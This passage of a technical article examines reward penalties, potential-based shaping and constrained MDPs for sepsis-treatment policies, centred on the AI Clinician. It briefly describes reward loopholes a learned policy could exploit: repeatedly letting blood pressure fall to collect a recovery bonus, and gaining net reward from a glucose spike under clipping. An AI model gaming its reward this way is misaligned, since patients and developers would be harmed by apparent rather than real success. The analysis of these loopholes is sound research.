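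The earlier decision loses 9.9 points rather than 30 because the policy could still avoid the penalty at the next step. In general, a future penalty lowers the value of an earlier decision by the penalty itself or by the value given up to avoid it, whichever is smaller, after discounting. A loss penalty on the current recommendation can change earlier values only indirectly, by changing the network's predictions for later states.

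### What 30 points are worth

Festor and colleagues found the penalty of 30 by trial and error and report that it was "necessary and sufficient to alter the AI policy". Its clinical meaning depends on the size of the final reward, which they describe only as positive for survival at 90 days and negative for death. The original AI Clinician used +100 and −100, and Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, list these values among the standard rewards in earlier sepsis work. If the revised version kept them, a penalty of 30 is equivalent to 15 percentage points of survival probability, so the policy should make a hazardous choice only when it estimates that this would raise survival by more than 15 points over the best safe alternative, leaving aside later penalties.

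Discounting makes the penalty somewhat heavier relative to survival, because the penalty applies immediately and the reward for survival comes only at the end. With 18 steps remaining and γ = 0.99, the 200-point difference between survival and death shrinks to about 167, so a 30-point penalty offsets a gain of about 18 percentage points in the probability of survival.

Repetition matters more, because seven hazardous steps subtract 210 points, which exceeds the difference in reward between survival and death. The penalty's weight relative to survival therefore also depends on step length. Leaving low blood pressure untreated for four hours subtracts 30 points with four-hour steps and 120 with hourly ones. Festor and colleagues analysed 984,269 steps, but the 17,083 admissions behind the original AI Clinician could supply at most about 307,000 four-hour steps, so their steps were shorter unless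 they had many more patients.

A penalty of 15 percentage points is hard to defend as the harm done by one hazardous dose. The main harm in these scenarios is a higher risk of death, which the survival reward already includes, so the penalty would count it twice. The penalty makes more sense as a correction for misleading records. Festor and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to leave low pressure untreated when patients had lower organ-failure scores and lower lactate. Many of those patients would have survived anyway, which can make the omission look safer than it is. A penalty can offset this bias, but it should then match the size of the bias, which trial and error does not measure. There is also no reason to expect the same bias in all four scenarios, and Festor and colleagues note that developers could tune a separate penalty for each.

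Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, warn that this way of choosing a reward can lead to overfitting, where the reward suits the conditions used to tune it and works less well elsewhere. Developers can guard against this by using one group of patients to choose the penalty and another to count hazards. Festor and colleagues report hazard counts for the training records.

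### Additions that leave the best policy unchanged

Developers often add intermediate rewards for a different purpose, to speed up learning when the outcome arrives only at the end of a stay. Potential-based reward shaping does this without changing which policy is best. It assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the change in potential at each step:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

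Suppose Φ is −30 while mean arterial pressure is below 55 and 0 otherwise, and ignore discounting. The policy loses 30 points when the pressure falls below 55 and regains them when it recovers. It also regains them if the stay ends while the pressure is still low, because the end of a stay has a potential of zero. For a patient who starts with normal pressure, the additions sum to zero whatever the treatment. With discounting, they sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the patient's first state, which no later treatment can change. Shaping shifts all 25 action values in a state by the same amount, so it doesn't change which action is best.

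Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this result and traced well-known failures of reward shaping to added rewards that lack this form. An example would be a reward of 30 points for every recovery from low pressure, with no deduction when the pressure falls. A policy could collect it repeatedly by letting the pressure drop and then raising it again. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the decision problem, any other change to the reward except rescaling may alter the best policy.

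The 30-point penalty depends on the treatment, and the policy never regains the points. It can therefore change the best policy, as Festor and colleagues intended. Potential-based shaping would have been the wrong tool for them, because a hazardous dose that was best under the survival reward would have remained best. As Xu and colleagues point out, leaving the best policy unchanged is desirable only if the mortality reward already defines ideal behaviour. Their own reward combines a potential with a treatment cost:

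R = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − λ · C(a)

Φ measures how close the patient is to normal physiology, and C(a) grows with the intensity of treatment. Over a stay, the changes in Φ largely cancel, leaving only the difference between its final and initial values, while the treatment penalties add up. This reward has no separate bonus for survival, so a policy earns a high reward by bringing the patient to a healthy state with little treatment.

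### How many hazardous decisions remained

Festor and colleagues compared the clinicians' recorded choices with what each policy would have recommended at the same steps.

| Decision-maker | Hazardous decisions | Share of 984,269 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% |
| Penalised AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92% |

Festor and colleagues emphasise that the penalised policy made 12% fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians. The original policy, which had no penalty, had already achieved more than half of that reduction. Adding the penalty reduced the original policy's hazardous decisions by only 1,150, or about 6%.

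Some of those 1,150 may not be due to the penalty. Komorowski and colleagues obtained the original policy by policy iteration, whereas the revised one came from Q-learning. The two methods can produce different policies from limited data even with the same reward. Retraining the original policy by Q-learning without the penalty would separate the two effects.

The clinicians' total is also slightly uncertain. Their counts for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. A step that matches both A and C, or both B and D, would count only once in the total. Only 356 steps match C, so for these overlaps to explain the difference, at least 644 steps would have to match both B and D.

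A penalty worth 15 percentage points of survival changed surprisingly little. One likely reason is the way the AI Clinician represents patients. The original version recommends the same treatment to everyone in each of its 750 states. If the revised version does the same, patients above and below a scenario's threshold can share a state. Suppose that a tenth of the untreated patients in some state have a pressure below 55. Leaving patients in that state untreated then incurs an average penalty of 3 points, equivalent to 1.5 percentage points of survival, which may well be too small to change the recommendation. Raising the penalty would push the policy towards treating everyone in that state, including the nine-tenths who may not need it. Splitting the states at the scenario thresholds would let the policy distinguish the patients at risk.

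The reduction may also overstate the improvement in treatment. The penalised policy recommended low-dose vasopressors more often, and Festor and colleagues suggest that it was correcting untreated low blood pressure. That is plausible, but scenario A applies only when the patient receives no vasopressor, so even the smallest dose avoids the penalty, including when the patient's pressure stays at 50. Counting the steps with low pressure and only a minimal vasopressor dose would show how often the policy avoided the penalty this way.

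A fixed rule would prevent these doses more effectively than a penalty. All four scenarios depend on recorded measurements, so a program could block every matching recommendation before a doctor saw it. A penalty allows exceptions when the estimated gain in survival is large enough. This is useful only if the policy can distinguish the exceptional patients from the others, and a policy that recommends one treatment for each of 750 broad states often can't.

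### Comparing policies trained on different rewards

Festor and colleagues used off-policy evaluation to estimate the value of each policy. The original policy scored 99.5, the penalised policy 90 and the clinicians 0. The first two scores are not directly comparable, because the penalised policy's score includes deductions that the original policy's does not. If π′ is the penalised policy, its score is

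V′(π′) = V(π′) − 30 · H(π′)

where V(π′) is its value under the original reward and H(π′) is the expected number of hazardous decisions per patient, with later ones discounted. If H were about 0.32, or one hazardous decision for every three patients, the penalties would account for the entire difference of 9.5 points and both policies would have the same estimated survival. If H were close to zero, the difference would represent a loss of almost five percentage points of survival. The score of 90 is compatible with either.

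Festor and colleagues recognise that penalties lower the score, but point out that the penalised policy still scores far above the clinicians, whose value they calculated without penalties. This comparison is valid, since removing the penalties could only raise the penalised policy's score of 90. But it does not support their conclusion that there was no real trade-off between safety and performance. To test that, they would need to score both learned policies under the survival reward alone and report the hazards separately.

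*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* uses the same measure, estimated mortality, to compare seven policies trained with different rewards. Estimated mortality ranges from 11.3% to 17.2% across the policies, compared with 14.5% for clinicians.

The values in the Festor study are also implausible. With final rewards of +100 and −100 and no discounting, a value of 99.5 implies one death in 400 patients, and a value of 0 implies that half die. Among the MIMIC-III patients used to build the original AI Clinician, 18.9% died within 90 days, which would give the clinicians a value of about 62. Discounting would lower this value, but not normally to zero. Either the estimates are badly wrong or the final rewards were not +100 and −100. Different final rewards would also change the exchange rate of 15 percentage points.

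When Festor and colleagues repeatedly resampled the data, the original policy's score had an interquartile range of 99.5 to 99.5. The estimate could still be unreliable, because a few heavily weighted survivors can dominate almost every sample. Rare treatments can also produce near-perfect results. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* describes this problem in GYMIC, a sepsis simulator built from patient data. Some treatments appeared only a few times in the data and always ended well, so they guarantee survival in the simulator even though they could be very harmful in practice.

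### Reasons missing from the records

In scenarios A and C, clinicians made the supposedly hazardous choice more than half the time. They may have been neglecting these patients, but they may also have had good reasons that are missing from the records. For example, if bleeding around a patient's brain leads to spasms in the brain's arteries, doctors may deliberately use vasopressors to keep the blood pressure unusually high, which can match scenario B. A patient near the end of life may receive no vasopressor because further treatment would be futile, which matches scenario A if the pressure is low.

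Festor and colleagues reply that they restricted the data to patients with sepsis and tried to exclude those for whom doctors had limited or withdrawn treatment. They argue that the remaining errors should therefore result mainly from time pressure, lack of resources or other unrecorded factors. They concede that some end-of-life patients probably remained and that clinicians made some of the flagged decisions knowingly, for good reasons.

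The reply answers only part of the objection, because "other unrecorded factors" could include the medical reasons at issue. The exclusion of dying patients also has a gap that affects scenario A, because it misses patients whose doctors decided never to start vasopressors. The study followed the procedure of Komorowski and colleagues, who identified withdrawal of treatment by looking for patients who had received vasopressors, had stopped receiving them by the end of the data and died within 24 hours.

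These omissions make the clinicians' hazard count too high, but they could bias the learned policy either towards or away from vasopressors. Withholding the drug looks more dangerous than it is when the records include dying patients who received none, and safer than it is when they include otherwise well patients whose doctors tolerated low blood pressure. The 30-point penalty pushes the policy towards treatment in both cases, which could unnecessarily expose patients who tolerate low pressure well to the drug's risks.

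A later simulation study, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, addresses the related objection that sepsis treatment has no agreed standard of correctness. It acknowledges that an unusually high or low dose could be right for some patients. Its designers chose unsafe recommendations that most clinicians would consider inappropriate, and an independent panel of intensive-care doctors checked them. Agreement among doctors supports penalising a dose for a typical patient, but it cannot show that a particular clinician was wrong to give it. Doctors could estimate how many of the 21,489 flagged decisions had a medical justification by reading the clinicians' notes in MIMIC-III for a sample of them.

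## How a constraint cost differs from a reward

Festor and colleagues penalised each hazardous decision by 30 points, and their policy still made 18,929 such decisions. They chose the size of the penalty, but not how many hazardous decisions would remain. With a constraint, developers choose how much hazard to allow, and training looks for the policy that earns the most reward within that limit.

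### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is a decision problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The sepsis task has this form, with one reward to maximise. The constrained version, or CMDP, can have several costs, each with its own limit:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cᵢ,ₜ] ≤ dᵢ for every cost i

The expectation E averages over the patients the policy might treat and the chance events during their stays. A policy is feasible if it keeps every expected total at or below its limit, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. Sometimes no policy is feasible, and the problem has no solution until the developers relax a limit, whereas a reward penalty always produces some policy, however hazardous.

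A signal is a constraint cost if its total must stay within a limit, whatever its name or sign. The standard reference, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), describes a controller that minimises one cost while keeping others within limits, so the main objective is also a cost. In *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs*, Jain, Vaswani and colleagues (2022) instead call the constrained signal a reward, whose total must stay above a threshold. Reversing the sign turns either version into the other.

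| | Reward | Constraint cost |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Ranks the feasible policies | Decides which policies are feasible |
| Units | Points on a scale that developers choose | Whatever the limit counts, such as abrupt dose changes per patient |
| Is more always better? | Yes | No, and less is better only while the total exceeds the limit |
| Once the total meets the limit | Still decides between policies | Has no further influence |

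Multiplying every reward by ten does not change the solution of a CMDP, because the same feasible policy still has the highest expected return. A limit of one hazardous dose per fifty patients, for example, would mean the same on any reward scale. With a reward penalty, multiplying the survival reward by ten makes the penalty for each hazard a tenth as large relative to that reward, unless the developers also multiply λ by ten.

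The last row of the table is the most debatable. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the hazard further does not make the system usefully safer. This fits a tolerance such as a bridge's maximum load better than it fits abrupt dose changes, because a change that a doctor could avoid at no loss is worth avoiding even when the average is already under the limit. In a CMDP, two feasible policies with equal reward count as equally good, even if one causes twice as many abrupt changes. Developers who care about the difference can keep a small penalty in the reward alongside the limit.

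### Two policies and one limit

Suppose a hospital can choose between two treatment policies. Gradual dosing earns an expected reward of 8 and causes 0.05 abrupt dose changes per patient. Abrupt dosing earns 11 and causes 0.35. The cost limit is 0.10, and there is no discounting. These numbers are hypothetical, but the rewards are close to the York study's estimates for its modified and original policies.

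A reward penalty subtracts λ points for each abrupt change:

| λ | Gradual: 8 − 0.05λ | Abrupt: 11 − 0.35λ | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.75 | 9.25 | Abrupt |
| 10 | 7.50 | 7.50 | Tie |
| 15 | 7.25 | 5.75 | Gradual |

The tie comes at λ = 10 because abrupt dosing adds 3 points of reward and 0.30 abrupt changes, and 3 / 0.30 = 10.

Giving every patient abrupt dosing would violate the constraint. Giving every patient gradual dosing satisfies it but produces only half the abrupt changes allowed. The hospital can increase the expected reward by giving abrupt dosing to a randomly chosen share q of its patients and gradual dosing to the rest. The average number of abrupt changes is then 0.05 + 0.30q, which reaches the limit of 0.10 when q is one sixth. At that share, the expected reward is 8 + 3/6 = 8.5, the highest possible for any mixture of the two policies within the limit.

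No fixed penalty weight makes this mixture the only best policy. Abrupt dosing for everyone maximises the penalised reward when λ is below 10, and gradual dosing for everyone does when λ is above 10. At exactly 10, the mixture scores 8.5 − 10 × 0.10 = 7.5, the same as both pure policies and every other mixture of them. An algorithm that maximises the penalised reward could return any of these, including abrupt dosing for everyone, which causes three and a half times as many abrupt changes as the limit allows. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls the belief that the right weight solves the problem "the scalarization fallacy". With a fixed weight, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a deterministic best policy, meaning one that never chooses at random. If every deterministic policy falls short of the constrained optimum,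 maximising the penalised reward is not enough to find it.

Raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.13 would let the hospital use abrupt dosing for more patients and earn 8.8, so each extra abrupt change is worth 10 points, which is what the weight of 10 measures. A limit therefore implies an exchange rate between hazard and reward, even though nobody has to state one in advance. Clinicians who find that rate absurd have a reason to reconsider the limit.

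When reward estimates change, a fixed weight and a fixed limit can affect the policy differently. Suppose that developers choose λ = 12, which favours gradual dosing, and that further records then raise the estimated reward of abrupt dosing from 11 to 15. The penalised score of abrupt dosing becomes 10.8, against 7.4 for gradual dosing, so the policy switches and abrupt changes rise from 0.05 to 0.35 per patient. Under the limit, abrupt changes stay at 0.10 per patient and the expected reward rises to about 9.2. The limit therefore reduces the harm if the new estimate is wrong, as estimates from off-policy evaluation often are, but it denies five patients in six a much better treatment if the estimate is right.

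### Treatment by lottery

The constrained optimum is awkward in a hospital because chance decides which patient receives which treatment. Szepesvári, writing about websites and self-driving cars, observes that randomisation is often "just too hard to sell" because it raises questions of accountability, reproducibility and explainability. Developers can make a random choice reproducible by recording how the computer generated it, but that doesn't explain to a patient why they received one treatment rather than another.

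Clinical trials also assign treatments at random, but patients normally consent, and the trial is meant to find out which treatment is better. The lottery in the example has no such purpose. By the policy's estimates, each of the five patients who receive gradual dosing forgoes 3 points of reward so that the hospital's average stays within its limit. The sixth faces seven times the others' risk of an abrupt change. A doctor could not justify either treatment by the patient's condition.

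If the hospital rejects the lottery, its best option with these two policies is gradual dosing for everyone, which gives up 0.5 points of expected reward. On the York study's scale, where 30 points separate survival from death, that would be about 1.7 percentage points of survival, or one patient in 60, if the whole difference came from the final reward. Szepesvári shows with a two-state example that, in other problems, ruling out randomisation can lose as much reward as the entire gap between the best and the worst policy.

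Describing the patients in more detail is often a better solution. Suppose that one patient in six is in sudden shock, and that abrupt dosing adds 12 points for these patients but only 1.2 for the others. The average gain is still 3. If abrupt dosing adds 0.30 abrupt changes in both groups, giving it only to patients in shock keeps the average at 0.10 and raises the expected reward to 10, compared with 8.5 for the lottery. This rule is also deterministic, and a doctor can explain it at the bedside. A lottery between patients the policy cannot distinguish may therefore mean that its state omits something important.

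Even when randomisation helps, the policy needs little of it. Szepesvári reports, from Altman's book, that any solvable CMDP with n limits has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states. With a single limit, a model with 750 states, like the AI Clinician's, would need to randomise between two actions in at most one of them. Developers could remove that randomisation by having the policy always choose whichever action keeps the total cost within the limit, and they would probably lose little reward unless many patients pass through that state.

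This gives a feasible deterministic policy, but not necessarily the best one, which may be hard to find. With two or more limits, even checking whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large problem. The search is much easier if the policy can be randomised and the reward and costs share a discount factor. Both expected totals are then weighted sums of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so the search becomes a linear programme, which can be solved efficiently.

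An expected-cost limit also makes one patient's treatment depend on who else is in the hospital. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a single deterministic policy is best whatever mix of patients arrives. Szepesvári's two-state example shows that this is not always true in a CMDP. Suppose the hospital in the dosing example starts to include an equal number of patients who need no vasopressors and never have an abrupt change. The average over all patients halves, so the policy is now allowed to cause 0.20 abrupt changes per patient with sepsis, and the share of them who receive abrupt dosing rises from one sixth to one half, even though nothing about them has changed. Applying the limit only to patients with sepsis would prevent this, but a shift in severity among them could have a similar effect.

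A related difficulty can arise during a single stay. Under Bellman's principle of optimality, the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the plan has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that when limits apply to how often, on average, a policy takes certain actions, the only optimal policy can be one that violates this principle. The result concerns processes that can settle into separate groups of states and never leave them. Limits that every individual course of events must satisfy do not have this drawback. If the principle failed in treatment, the dose recommended on day three would be best only as part of a plan averaged over everyone at admission, and a doctor who solved the same problem afresh for that patient on day three could get a different answer.

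### Whether a cost is only a negative reward

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. If he is right, a constraint cost is an indirect way of writing a negative reward, and developers of treatment policies should concentrate on getting the reward right. Szepesvári concludes that constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) are genuinely different from ordinary problems, and that the hypothesis is too restrictive for problems with such constraints.

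Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They represent a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They prove that a reward computed from the latest step alone can reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. Four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

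- Completeness: the ranking compares any two distributions.
- Transitivity: the ranking contains no cycles.
- Independence: if A ranks at least as high as B, mixing both with the same share of a third option C does not reverse the order.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C ranks exactly level with B.

The fifth axiom requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories only scales the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor between 0 and 1.

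The dosing example violates two of these axioms, independence and continuity, if every infeasible policy ranks below every feasible one. Gradual dosing then ranks above abrupt dosing. Independence fails because mixing one part of each policy with five parts gradual dosing reverses that order: the mixture containing abrupt dosing is feasible and earns 8.5, while gradual dosing mixed with itself still earns 8. Continuity fails because gradual dosing ranks between the constrained optimum, which earns 8.5, and abrupt dosing for all, yet no mixture of those two ranks level with it. The optimum already uses the whole allowance, so adding any more abrupt dosing makes it infeasible and puts it below gradual dosing. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the same point with an animal that must gather food within a risk budget, and credits Bowling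 and colleagues with showing that such goals can violate both axioms.

The failure of independence does not settle the dispute in favour of constraints, because many doctors would consider independence a reasonable demand. It requires that the choice between two treatments not depend on what else is in the mixture, which in a hospital means the treatment of other patients. Without independence, a limit can express a goal that no reward can, but the arrival of healthier patients can also change a sick patient's dose. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws a more modest conclusion, that anyone who writes a goal as a reward should know what the five axioms rule out. Its examples include values that cannot be compared and attitudes to risk that depend on more than the expected total.

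The main reply in defence of rewards is that a CMDP with a fixed multiplier is an ordinary problem. The usual solution method combines reward and cost into one expression, the Lagrangian:

E[Σ γᵗ (rₜ − λcₜ)] + λd

For any fixed λ, the last term is the same for every policy, so only the expected total of the reward r − λc depends on the policy. Jain and colleagues note that the policy update is then one for an unconstrained problem with a combined reward. Training moves λ up or down until the policy meets the limit, but each step uses a single reward. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) place CMDPs in a wider class of goals that no fixed reward of this kind can express. They solve such problems by letting the reward change during training.

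In the dosing example, freezing λ just above 10 produces gradual dosing for everyone, which is feasible and earns 8 instead of 8.5. A hospital that refuses to randomise would have chosen this policy anyway. More generally, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state can be expressed with a reward of +1 when the action matches the policy and −1 when it doesn't. The hypothesis therefore holds for these policies, but this is little help to a developer, who would need to know the best policy before writing the reward.

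A simple penalty can also miss the best deterministic policy. Suppose that a third policy earns 8.3 with 0.09 abrupt changes per patient, which makes it the best of the three deterministic policies within the limit of 0.10. Gradual dosing scores higher than this policy when λ is above 7.5, and abrupt dosing scores higher when λ is below about 10.4, so no λ selects it. Comparing the three policies' costs with the limit does find it. A penalty and a limit therefore still differ even if the hospital bans lotteries.

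Ray and colleagues make a practical case for separate signals in the paper that introduced OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks with separate rewards and costs. They cite the reward hypothesis, which they do not reject, as a reason to think that cost functions can express a vast range of constraints. Their main objection to a fixed penalty is that nobody can calculate the correct weight from a safety requirement before training. If the weight is too small, the program learns hazardous behaviour, and if it is too large, the program may learn nothing useful. A fixed weight also does not keep a robot safe while it is still learning by trial and error, they argue. Offline reinforcement learning avoids that danger because it tries nothing on patients, but the difficulty of choosing a weight fully remains, as the trial-and-error choice of 30 points for the AI Clinician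 shows.

Critics reply that developers can misspecify a cost as easily as a reward, so a constraint only moves the problem from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues answer that prohibitions transfer between tasks better than goals do, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. This is plausible for some medical hazards. A cost that counts abrupt vasopressor changes could apply to other kinds of shock as well as sepsis, while a penalty weight tuned against one survival reward would need tuning again. But easier transfer doesn't help if the cost itself is wrong, for example because it ignores blood pressure.

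Limiting an agent's cost can greatly reduce its reward, even when the two signals are separate. Across 18 Safety Gym tasks, an algorithm that adjusted the multiplier during training earned on average 24% of the reward of its unconstrained version. Its excess over the cost limit was only 2.6% of the unconstrained version's.

The choice also depends on the harm. In *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, Mahajan and Seymour (2026) suggest that some harms may be exchangeable with reward, while others, such as severe tissue damage, are better treated as bounds that no reward can justify exceeding. An abrupt dose change seems to belong with the exchangeable harms, because most doctors would accept one to save a life. The best argument for limiting such changes is therefore that clinicians can judge "one abrupt change per ten patients" more easily than "ten points per abrupt change".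 An expected-cost limit applies only to an average, so it would not provide an absolute bound anyway.

### Average safety and the individual patient

A limit of 0.10 abrupt changes per patient allows a policy to cause one change each in 10% of patients. It also allows ten changes each in 1% of patients, which could be far more dangerous for those affected.

| Measure | One change in 10% of patients | Ten changes in 1% of patients |
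|---|---|---|
| Average per patient | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Patients with at least one change | 10% | 1% |
| Patients with five or more changes | 0% | 1% |
| Average among the worst-affected 5% | 1 | 2 |
| Average among the worst-affected 1% | 1 | 10 |

The lottery has a similar problem. Its average is exactly 0.10 abrupt changes, but a patient who receives abrupt dosing can expect 0.35. A limit on the average does protect everyone if it is set to zero, because a count of abrupt changes can't be negative and so averages zero only if practically no patient has any.

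Ray and colleagues list several other forms of constraint. A per-step constraint applies the limit separately in every state:

E[c(s, a)] ≤ d for every state s

The average is over the actions the policy might choose in that state. For a deterministic policy and a cost of 0 or 1, any limit below 1 forbids the hazardous action outright. For a policy that randomises, the limit has to be very tight because the risk accumulates over steps. A 10% chance of an abrupt change at each of 18 steps gives an 85% chance of at least one during the stay. Keeping the expected total at 0.10 would require a limit of about 0.0056 per step. Developers can also enforce a per-step rule outside training with a safety filter, which replaces forbidden doses but, like any outright ban, makes no exception for emergencies.

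A chance constraint limits the share of patients whose total cost reaches some level C:

P(Σ cₜ ≥ C) ≤ δ

The result depends heavily on C. With C = 1 and δ = 5%, the constraint rejects the policy that causes one change in 10% of patients and accepts the one that causes ten changes in 1%. With C = 5 and δ = 0.5%, it does the reverse. A chance constraint also doesn't measure how far a patient's total exceeds C, so twenty changes count the same as five.

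A tail-risk constraint does take this into account, by limiting the average total among the worst-affected patients, such as the worst 1%. This average is called the conditional value at risk. In the table, the policy whose patients have at most one change meets a limit of 2 on the average for the worst-affected 1%, while the other policy, which averages 10, does not. Both policies meet the same limit when it applies to the worst 5%, so choosing the size of the tail is also a safety decision. Mahajan and Seymour explain that shrinking the tail towards zero brings the measure close to a worst-case criterion, which judges a policy by its single worst outcome. They prefer the tail measure to the variance, another common measure of risk, because the variance also penalises unexpectedly good outcomes.

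None of these constraints shows whether the affected patients have something in common. The 1% of patients who have ten abrupt changes might all have kidney disease. Szepesvári describes a robotics study that applied its constraint from many starting states at once, using a neural network to predict a multiplier for each. The medical equivalent would be a separate limit for each kind of patient at admission, which would also prevent healthier patients from loosening the limit for sicker ones. He warns that with so many constraints, a policy may need a memory of earlier events to avoid losing much of its reward.

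Stricter protection also requires more data. Suppose researchers could observe a policy's effects directly in 2,160 patients, the size of the York test set. If 10% of patients have one abrupt change each, the average is 0.10 per patient, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.013. If 1% have ten each, the average is the same but the margin is about 0.042. The average is therefore harder to verify for the policy that concentrates abrupt changes in a few patients, which is the one that most needs checking. An estimate for the worst-affected 1% would be based on about 22 patients. The uncertainty would usually be greater with off-policy evaluation.

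## How penalty weights and cost limits are set

The simplest way to set a penalty weight is to try several. Developers train one policy for each weight, then score each policy on held-out patients, measuring the survival reward and the number of hazardous decisions separately. They plot the two scores against each other and discard any policy that another one beats on both. The remaining policies form the Pareto frontier, and the developers choose one of them. The steeper the curve of reward against hazard at that point, the more reward they lose by reducing hazard further.

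In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) drew such curves for eight simulated robot tasks, training ten policies at each of 25 weights between 0.1 and 10. For a hopping robot, the curve was steep below a total cost of about 25, fairly flat up to about 300, and then steep again. A developer who tried only three or four weights could easily miss these bends. The best weight also differed between tasks, and results varied widely between runs with the same weight, so one run per weight can put the points in the wrong order.

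The right penalty weight depends on the scale of the reward, but a cost limit does not. In the hospital example, gradual dosing (8 points, 0.05 abrupt changes per patient) and abrupt dosing (11 points, 0.35 changes) tie at a weight of 10. If developers multiply all rewards by ten, the two tie at a weight of 100 instead. A weight of 15, which previously favoured gradual dosing, then favours abrupt dosing by about 105 points to 79.

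However, a limit has its own units. The example's limit of 0.10 becomes 10 if developers count changes per hundred patients. If they discount the cost by 1% a step, a change in the eighteenth step counts as only 0.84 of a change. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, avoided this discounting effect in their robot experiments by limiting the undiscounted total cost.

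### Capping the penalty: a steroid-dosing reward

Instead of searching for the best weight, developers can keep the penalty too small to outweigh survival. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, took this approach with glucocorticoids, steroid drugs that reduce inflammation but can raise blood sugar. Their policy chooses a daily dose for up to seven days. The final reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death, and one version of the reward adds two terms for each day:

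0.1 · clip((SOFAₜ − SOFAₜ₊₁)/4, −1, 1) + 0.05 · clip((Eₜ − Eₜ₊₁)/100, −1, 1)

SOFA is the organ-failure score, E is how far blood glucose exceeds 180 mg/dL, and "clip" changes values below −1 to −1 and values above 1 to 1. A day's change in organ failure can therefore add or subtract at most 0.10, and a day's change in glucose at most 0.05. Zhang, Liang and colleagues chose these bounds so that the intermediate terms would not override survival.

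The bounds ensure that every survivor scores higher than every patient who dies, because seven daily records contain six day-to-day changes, which together can add or subtract at most 0.9. But a policy chooses between probabilities of survival, so it can still give up some chance of survival for better daily scores. Each percentage point of survival adds 0.02 to the expected score, so the largest daily improvement in organ failure counts as much as five percentage points of survival, and the largest daily improvement in glucose counts as much as 2.5.

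Clipping also means that a temporary spike in glucose can increase the total reward. A jump from 180 to 480 in one day subtracts 0.05, but a fall back to 180 over three days adds 0.15, for a net gain of 0.10. Without clipping, rises and falls would almost cancel out over a stay, much as they do in potential-based shaping. Using smaller factors instead of clipping would avoid this problem.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward does not fully capture secondary infections and other harms of steroids.

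### Letting training adjust the weight

With a cost limit, training can search for the weight itself. The standard rule adjusts the Lagrange multiplier λ after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured cost − d))

Here η is a step size that developers choose. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the limit d and falls while the cost is below it, but never drops below zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation".

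In the hospital example, suppose η = 16, λ starts at 0, and training finds the best policy for the current λ before each update. Abrupt dosing exceeds the limit by 0.25, so the update raises λ by 4. Gradual dosing is 0.05 below the limit, so the update lowers λ by 0.8.

| Update | λ before | Best policy | Cost | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Abrupt | 0.35 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | Abrupt | 0.35 | 8 |
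| 3 | 8 | Abrupt | 0.35 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | Gradual | 0.05 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 11.2 | Gradual | 0.05 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 10.4 | Gradual | 0.05 | 9.6 |
| 7 | 9.6 | Abrupt | 0.35 | 13.6 |

Five updates with gradual dosing then bring λ from 13.6 back to 9.6, and the cycle repeats. Over the cycle's one abrupt step and five gradual ones, the cost averages (0.35 + 5 × 0.05)/6 = 0.10 and the reward averages (11 + 5 × 8)/6 = 8.5. The best lottery between the two policies has the same cost and reward, but no single step does.

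A smaller η keeps λ closer to 10, but the best policy still changes every time λ crosses 10. It also slows the start of training. With η = 1.6, the policy doses abruptly for about 25 updates before λ reaches 10. Multiplying the rewards by ten causes the same delay if η stays at 16, because λ then has to climb to 100 in steps of 4. Stooke and colleagues avoid having to retune η when the reward scale changes by rescaling the cost's contribution to each update to match the reward's. In a simple robot task, training then ran almost identically whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

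The multiplier λ can also respond in an all-or-nothing way, because for a fixed policy the Lagrangian is linear in λ and so is minimised at one end of the allowed range. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) replace this linear objective with one whose best λ they find by a short numerical search. They report that average costs stayed within the limit in all six of their test settings. Even with a steadier λ, a deterministic policy cannot have a cost of exactly 0.10 when the only choices cost 0.05 and 0.35.

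### Which policy to keep

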